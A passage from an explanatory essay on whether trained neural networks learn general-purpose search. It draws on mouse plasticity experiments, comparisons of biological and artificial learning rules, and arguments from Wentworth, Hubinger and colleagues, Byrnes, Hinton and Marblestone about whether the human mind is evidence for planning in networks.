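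To block synaptic change, the researchers gave neurons in this area a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, the enzyme in O'Reilly's theory. In brain slices, the light prevented new strengthening of synapses, and the researchers say it leaves earlier strengthening intact. They switched on the light for three seconds after every choice in 30 daily sessions. Five mice had the inhibitor and five littermates did not. The groups performed alike at first, but from about day 6 the mice with the inhibitor chose the better side less often and relied less on past rewards. The neurons' firing rates stayed normal, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

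Another five mice reached expert level before the light blocked plasticity in alternate sessions. The block had no detectable effect on their choices, but with so few animals a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Hattori and colleagues also say that forms of plasticity that don't depend on CaMKII could contribute. The block covered only one area, so synapses elsewhere could still have changed from trial to trial.

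The researchers then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in expert mice on about 13% of trials. On those trials, past rewards largely stopped influencing the mice's choices, and the mice relied on a fixed preference for one side instead. The influence mostly returned on the following trials. The record of past rewards probably survived outside the silenced neurons, because silencing them should have erased it if it existed only there. Hattori and colleagues suggest that other areas help maintain it.

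The results therefore support the idea that synapses in this area learn slowly and that fast choices depend on its activity. They are weaker evidence that its activity runs the whole inner learner, as it does in the artificial networks. The mice and the networks also learned different strategies. Water stayed at a spout until a mouse collected it, so a spout it had not chosen for a while was more likely to have some. The networks learned to exploit this by alternating between spouts, but the mice didn't.

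### The learning rule that built the model

Neither artificial network shows that a biological rule could build an inner learner, because backpropagation through time trained both. The main part of the update for a weight w is proportional to

δ × ∂log π(a)/∂w,

where δ is the reward prediction error and π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took. If the network expected 0.5 and received 1, then δ is +0.5 for every weight, so dopamine could plausibly broadcast it. The second factor is how much a small change in that weight would have raised the log probability of the action. It differs from weight to weight, and Wang and colleagues computed it by working backward through 100 to 300 steps of activity. A three-factor rule would have to replace it with a trace at the synapse.

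Whether that would be enough may depend on where the memory is. In the single-neuron example, the neuron holds the record of past rewards, so a synapse could keep a matching trace. LSTM units also have their own memory cells. Hattori and colleagues used simple recurrent units because biological neurons lack the LSTM's gates, so their network had to hold its memory in activity passing between neurons, a route that symmetric e-prop ignores. The bandit is easier in another way, since a reward follows every choice and remembering it can help on the next trial. So a truncated rule could probably build a simple inner learner more easily than a planner that is rewarded only at the end.

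The e-prop network that learned Fishing Derby from rewards does not show whether a local rule can produce an inner learner. The game's rules stayed the same, so playing well did not require learning anything new within an episode. A test for an inner learner would train a network on changing problems with a local rule, freeze its weights, and check whether its choices still improve as it works on new problems.

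The training schedule also matters. Hattori and colleagues updated their network's weights only after each 500-trial session, because they expected that with updates after every trial, the weights would do the trial-by-trial learning instead of the network's activity. Synapses in the brain may not pause between updates in this way. If they change quickly enough to follow the rewards, there is less need for neural activity to follow them.

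Evolution strategies would avoid backpropagation. They try random changes to all the weights, run each changed network for whole episodes, and move the weights towards the changes that earned more reward. The total reward of an episode already reflects how well the network adapted during it, so no error has to travel back through time. However, they suffer from the same kind of noise that slows node perturbation. The bandit network has about 10,000 weights, and if they all mattered equally, it would need about 10,000 episodes to estimate one update even roughly. Backpropagation through time needed 20,000 episodes for the entire training. In practice, weights differ in importance and noisy updates can still help, so evolution strategies could need far fewer episodes than this estimate suggests.

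If a network trained this way kept adapting after its weights were frozen, that would show that an inner learner can form without the gradient. It would be weaker evidence about the brain, because each synapse would have to hold a random change for a whole episode and then keep or reverse it according to the total reward.

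## The argument from human minds to trained networks

The Sokoban network and the bandit network each handle one narrow kind of problem. The case for expecting general search in larger networks often rests on another example, the human mind. Written out as premises, it goes like this:

1. People have a general, retargetable ability to search. Given an unfamiliar goal, they can work out a plan for it.
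2. They acquired that ability largely by learning, from objectives and experience that reward it.
3. Engineers train networks under similar pressures.
4. The brain's learning rule either resembles the one engineers use or differs in ways that don't affect whether search forms.
5. So trained networks will tend to acquire search too.

Someone who gave each of the first four premises an independent 80% chance of being true would give all four together a 41% chance. That is the chance that the human example supports the conclusion. Even if it doesn't, networks might learn to search because of other factors.

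### What people do when they plan

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, gives a strong version of the argument in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022). He starts from the job of a man called Benito, who over a couple of years built a prototype of an office, found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set moderation policies for an online forum and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. Benito did most of these things only once, so he can't have relied on a stored routine for each.

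Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. He thinks the way people do this is closer to settling each decision separately than to generating whole plans and throwing out the bad ones. Suppose a plan involves ten decisions with ten options each, and only one combination works. Checking whole plans could take ten billion attempts, but 100 checks are enough if each decision can be settled separately. In his account, people planning a trip to the grocery store notice that time is scarce and shops are plentiful, find a free slot in the calendar, and then pick whichever shop is nearby.

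Problem relaxation means setting most of a problem's constraints aside and solving what is left. In a maze without walls, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line is still a useful guide when the walls are back in place. The search program A* can use this length to choose which partial route to extend. If one route has covered 3 metres and ends 10 metres from the exit in a straight line, its estimated total is 13 metres. If another has covered 5 metres and ends 6 metres away, its estimated total is 11, so A* extends that one. The same method works when the exit moves, though the distances have to be recalculated. Wentworth argues that many such rules of thumb depend far more on the environment than on the goal, which is how a planner could be both efficient and retargetable.

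His definition is looser than the definition of a search circuit because it covers only inputs and outputs. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that it seems to include solving a set of equations by a fixed formula. A table listing a route to every place in town would arguably meet it too. Human planning probably meets the stricter definition, since choosing among free slots in a calendar means comparing candidates. But the evidence for that is behaviour and introspection, and nobody has traced the mechanism in a human brain as researchers did in the Sokoban network.

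It is more doubtful that human search is retargetable in the strict sense. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), Wentworth proposes finding the search process inside an AI and connecting it directly to a goal that engineers choose. A commenter asked whether the same would work on an adult human whose brain could be fully read and edited, and expected that it would not. Wentworth expected that it basically would, but that the result would be quite unlike a normal person, because most people act out of habit most of the time and hardly use their search process. If humans, the only known general planners, rely so little on search, then a network could match much of human competence while doing little search.

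### Why training might favour a planner

The human example would be weak evidence about trained networks without some reason why learning should lead to search. Wentworth takes his main reason from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They argue that training methods are "generally biased in favor of selecting learned algorithms with lower complexity". A hard task may need very complicated behaviour, and a short way to specify such behaviour is to specify a search for it. The network also needs less built-in knowledge if it can work out the important features of a situation when it meets them.

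The town from the earlier example shows when this works. A table must store an entry for every ordered pair of places, while a planner must store only a map and a search procedure. We assume that four streets meet at each place, so there are twice as many streets as places, and that the search procedure takes as much storage as 20,000 table entries.

| Places in the town | Size of the table | Size of the map and planner |
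|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9,900 | 20,200 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 22,000 |

In the small town the table is more compact, so a bias towards simplicity favours memorizing. This reverses only if the world is large or varied enough, and Wentworth's argument does require varied training.

He explains the bias with a version of the volume hypothesis. The fewer weights an algorithm needs, the more weights are free to take any value, so the algorithm occupies more of the space of possible weights. Suppose, for example, that each weight that matters must fall within a particular tenth of its range. An algorithm that depends on 10 weights then fills one part in 10¹⁰ of the space, and one that depends on 12 fills one part in 10¹², so a random draw is 100 times as likely to land on the simpler one.

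Ivan Vendrov, commenting on the post, thinks this is the wrong account of current training. On what he calls the standard explanation, weight decay favours small weights rather than short descriptions, and the two can conflict. Suppose a network must output 2 and has 100 identical inputs of 1. A single weight of 2 works, with a squared value of 4. A hundred weights of 0.02 also work, and their squares sum to only 0.04, so weight decay favours the solution with more weights. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some unpublished mathematics suggesting that the two preferences are roughly equivalent. Vendrov said that this would change his mind.

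The experiments described earlier partly support Vendrov. Gradient descent often reached networks that were rare among random draws, so volume alone doesn't determine what training finds. In the addition experiments, networks trained by backpropagation without weight decay never stopped relying on memorized answers. The bias towards compact algorithms therefore depends partly on the learning rule. This matters for the argument from human minds because the compactness argument assumes a rule with that bias, and nobody knows whether the brain's rule has it.

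Wentworth's other reason is that search is recursive. Planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, includes planning a route to San Francisco or Sacramento. A single process that accepts any start and end can solve all of these problems, so it is more compact than a separate planner for each. The post as a whole moved Vendrov substantially towards expecting search, but he accepted this argument only for recurrent networks, not for transformers, which process their input in a fixed number of layers. That restriction probably matters less now, since a language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back also works in a loop.

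Commenters on Wentworth's retargeting proposal raised a problem with efficiency. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten, or a million, and then most of the skill lies in how it generates those plans. One commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with rules of thumb for judging who is winning. If its goal became having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but its rules of thumb and tables of solved endgames would be useless. On this view, training pushes systems towards specialized machinery because it is much faster.

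Wentworth replied that relaxation produces new rules of thumb for new goals. Another participant added that a system too specialized to handle new tasks wouldn't be general intelligence. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that training will produce a general system. The Sokoban network is fairly specialized, since it can plan towards new targets but not towards a new kind of goal.

### How the brain's rule might compare

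In his argument, Wentworth treats learning rules as interchangeable. He discusses evolved, trained and selected systems together and expects all of them to favor compactness. The premise about learning rules could turn out in four ways.

| The brain's learning rule | What follows for networks |
|---|---|
| Closely approximates backpropagation | The human example carries over, if the other premises hold |
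| Differs, but leads to the same algorithms | The same |
| Differs, and favours search more than backpropagation does | The human example makes search in networks look too likely |
| Differs, and favours search less | The human example makes search in networks look less likely than it is |

O'Reilly holds the view in the top row. He thinks gradient descent may be uniquely efficient at searching enormous spaces of possible weights, and that the neocortex does something very close to it. His theory also gives some support to the premise about similar pressures, because in it the cortex learns by predicting what happens next, and engineers first train language models to predict the next piece of text. But the teaching signal in his theory is the difference between a prediction and an outcome about a tenth of a second later. A planner that considers candidates over several seconds needs to assign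 credit much further back in time. So the cortex could approximate backpropagation between its areas without approximating backpropagation through time, which trained the Sokoban network.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, is more doubtful about backpropagation in the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised in 2026), he says that error-driven learning in a single layer of synapses is easy for biology, but that sending errors through several layers is "at best a complicated procedure, and at worst totally impossible". He suggests that evolution sometimes avoided the problem through pattern separation, in which a very wide layer of neurons mixes its inputs in random combinations that don't have to be learned. Some of these combinations turn out to be useful, and a single layer of adjustable synapses after them can pick out the useful ones.

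Byrnes's larger disagreement is about what kind of algorithm the brain runs. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, he says that an AI built like a brain would differ from any known algorithm but have much in common with actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, in which one part chooses actions, another estimates how good things are, and a learned model of the world predicts what each action would lead to. According to AI researcher Adam Marblestone's essay in *Asterisk*, Byrnes expects such a system to learn continually, and doubts that today's language models will scale to true general intelligence. Marblestone also describes the opposing view, common among AI researchers, that a large enough language model may hold enough knowledge to do without continual learning or an explicit world model.

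If Byrnes is right, the human example is evidence about model-based reinforcement learning and weaker evidence about language models. Someone who accepts this view could still expect networks with a learned world model, such as some that play games or control robots, to use search.

### Hinton's change of mind

Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that the difference could favour the machines. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Sara Brown reports that he had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain. By the time of the talk she describes, in May 2023, he believed that large language models knew a thousand times as much as a person while having far fewer connections. Three years earlier, he, Lillicrap and colleagues had argued that the brain might approximate backpropagation.

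Hinton gave his reasons in the abstract of a lecture later that month, which appears in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). A digital model can run as many identical copies. The copies can study different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Analog hardware, which computes with the physical quirks of one particular device, can't do this, because its weights are useless on another device. A younger device has to learn by imitating an older one's outputs, which Hinton calls slow and painful. Digital computers can also run backpropagation, which he says "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". He concluded that digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and repeated this in the abstract of a talk at MIT late that year, *Will Digital Intelligence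 Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023).

The comparison covers only procedures "yet found", and the brain may use one that nobody has found. The MIT abstract also attributes the chatbots' enormous knowledge to sharing between copies, which would be an advantage under many learning rules. The small number of connections in a language model is better evidence that the rules differ. If a language model stores more knowledge than a brain in fewer connections, its learning rule may be better at packing knowledge into them.

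Even then, a better learning rule could make a network more likely to search in one task and less likely in another. Hinton's claim concerns acquiring knowledge, and a rule that stores facts more efficiently also makes memorizing easier. In a town of 400 places, the table has 159,600 entries, while the map and planner take the space of 20,800. If a better rule could store ten entries in the space that one took before, the table would shrink to the equivalent of 15,960 and become the more compact of the two, unless the rule also made the planner much smaller. On the other hand, an exact gradient gives neurons credit for their indirect effects, and a mechanism that proposes candidates early and evaluates them later depends heavily on those effects.

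### Training signals

Marblestone thinks this dispute should be about training signals (what engineers call the objective or the reward) instead of learning rules. He divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and says that modern AI has substantially mastered the first two. He thinks training signals are still deeply underexplored, and that they are what researchers still have to learn from the brain.

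Marblestone builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards. Rewards for survival and reproduction would come too late to teach a young animal anything, so evolution built in many intermediate ones, such as rewards for food, warmth, play, exploration and social contact. He says this is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social deception, though the learning parts of their brains are organized in largely the same way.

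As evidence, he cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain in which Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution specified the teacher in detail and left the learner fairly generic. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each projecting to its own compartment of the brain region that forms associations. Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's theory is far from confirmed in its details. The cell counts are indirect evidence, since innate reflexes and hormone control might also need a variety of cells.

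On Marblestone's account, the premise about learning rules is fairly safe, and the weak one is that engineers train networks under pressures similar to those that shape human minds. A child at play who decides to build a tower, then to knock it down, then to hide the blocks is practising with several goals in one environment. If play is rewarding in itself, the child gets years of practice at taking on arbitrary goals, which is close to direct training in retargetability. The Sokoban network was rewarded for a single goal over two billion steps, so nothing in its training favoured developing anything else.

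Engineers do train language models on more varied goals. Each request is in effect a new goal, and training rewards the model for meeting it. Training therefore puts a chatbot under pressures much closer to a person's than those on a game-playing network. But many requests resemble ones in the training data, and a model could handle them by combining stored solutions, without comparing plans. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Wentworth's post, points out that animals often face problems for which they can't have memorized even a nearly correct response, and that they sometimes die if they fail. He thinks this is a direct pressure towards generality, beyond any preference for compact algorithms. The premise holds to the extent that a network's training includes such problems.

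### Did the genome supply the search?

An older objection to the claim that people learned to search is that evolution built the machinery and childhood only fills it in. Byrnes, who thinks the cortex starts out useless, lists several opponents of his view. They include evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that the mind has innate specialized modules. They also include researchers who compare evolution to the long first phase of training a language model, which would make a newborn like a network that engineers have already trained and only need to adjust.

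Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, in the sense that its first outputs are no more useful than chance. He gives several kinds of evidence:

- **Newborns.** He cites a 2023 article by Blumberg and Adolph, according to which the cortex doesn't control the eyes, face or limbs at birth and gradually comes to do so over the first year and beyond. He attributes useful behaviour at birth to the brainstem and hypothalamus.
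- **Uniformity.** Areas of the cortex that handle vision, language and planning have broadly similar structure. One learning algorithm with different inputs could explain that, and Byrnes can't see how an innate program for each skill would.
- **Random wiring.** The cerebellum alone has about 50 billion granule cells, which perform pattern separation. The genome holds less than a gigabyte. Even if it did nothing else, it would have about one bit for every six of these cells, far too little to specify their connections one by one.

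Some of this evidence is inconclusive. Cortical control that appears during the first year could come from learning or from growth on a genetic schedule. Byrnes warns that studies of newborns are hard to interpret, citing a decades-long dispute over whether babies who stick out their tongues are imitating adults. He is confident of his hypothesis but acknowledges that few neuroscientists have taken a position on it.

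More importantly, a learned cortex doesn't imply learned search. Byrnes says that learning from scratch is compatible with a lot of innate structure, including the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring and the inference algorithm, meaning the rules by which the cortex uses what it has learned to produce an output. The inference algorithm could include a planning procedure. The brain would then learn its map of the world from scratch and use an inherited procedure to plan with it. The size of the genome doesn't rule this out, since a basic search program fits in about 10 kilobytes, a hundred-thousandth of a gigabyte, although a genome would have to encode it as instructions for growing neurons.

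This possibility fits Byrnes's comparison with model-based reinforcement learning fairly well. Engineers who build such systems usually write the planner themselves and let the system learn the world model and the values. If the cortex works that way, people are evidence that a system with a built-in planner can plan, but not that a planner will form during training.

One reply is to count evolution as part of the training. Natural selection rewarded animals that planned well, and gradient descent on a network has to do the work of both evolution and childhood. Wentworth's argument allows for this, since he applies it to evolved systems as well as trained ones. I expect the reply to save at least part of the argument from human minds, because selection that favoured planning did produce planners.

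Comparing training to evolution, however, weakens the argument more than it first appears to. Evolution keeps variations that work, as evolution strategies do, instead of following gradients, so the argument now involves an entirely different learning rule. Evolution also passes everything through the genome, which has room for a short procedure for finding good moves but not for a large table of them. Nothing comparable limits a network with billions of adjustable weights. If that bottleneck is why people have general search, Hubinger and colleagues' point about compression applies fully to the genome, but it applies to a large network only as far as weight decay and limited size substitute for the bottleneck.

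The other reply is that some of the relevant mechanisms seem to depend on learning. Mice whose synapses couldn't strengthen normally in the orbitofrontal cortex didn't get better at tracking rewards, even though they had inherited the same wiring as their littermates. This supports the view that learning produces an ability that operates within a single session, but the task was tracking rewards between two water spouts, and nobody has done an equivalent experiment for planning.

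### A different rule as the existence proof

If people did learn to search within their lifetimes, that would prove that the brain's learning rule can produce search, given human experience and wiring. It wouldn't prove that backpropagation can too if the brain uses a different rule.

Backpropagation has already produced networks that plan, at least in Sokoban, so the human example is not needed to show that this is possible. The example supports the claim that trained networks could plan in any domain, as people do, since the networks whose internals researchers have studied plan in only one.

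A better answer is that backpropagation should be able to do whatever a weaker rule can. A synapse in the brain probably gets less accurate information about its effects than a weight in a network does, so if search formed in the brain, it should form more easily with the exact gradient. This argument is plausible for how well a network fits its training data, but less convincing for which algorithm it learns, because a rule that is better at reaching every solution is also better at reaching shortcuts. A network that can get its reward by memorizing more of the world has less need to learn to plan, and the brain may have learned to plan partly because memorizing was hard for it.

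A learning rule that is close to the gradient isn't guaranteed to produce the same algorithm, either. In the addition experiments, the result seemed to depend on whether the rule kept pushing the weights in directions that weight decay couldn't undo. The brain's rule might have a persistent bias of this kind, or its noise might average out. Until researchers know which, even strong evidence that the cortex approximates backpropagation wouldn't settle whether the two lead to the same algorithms.
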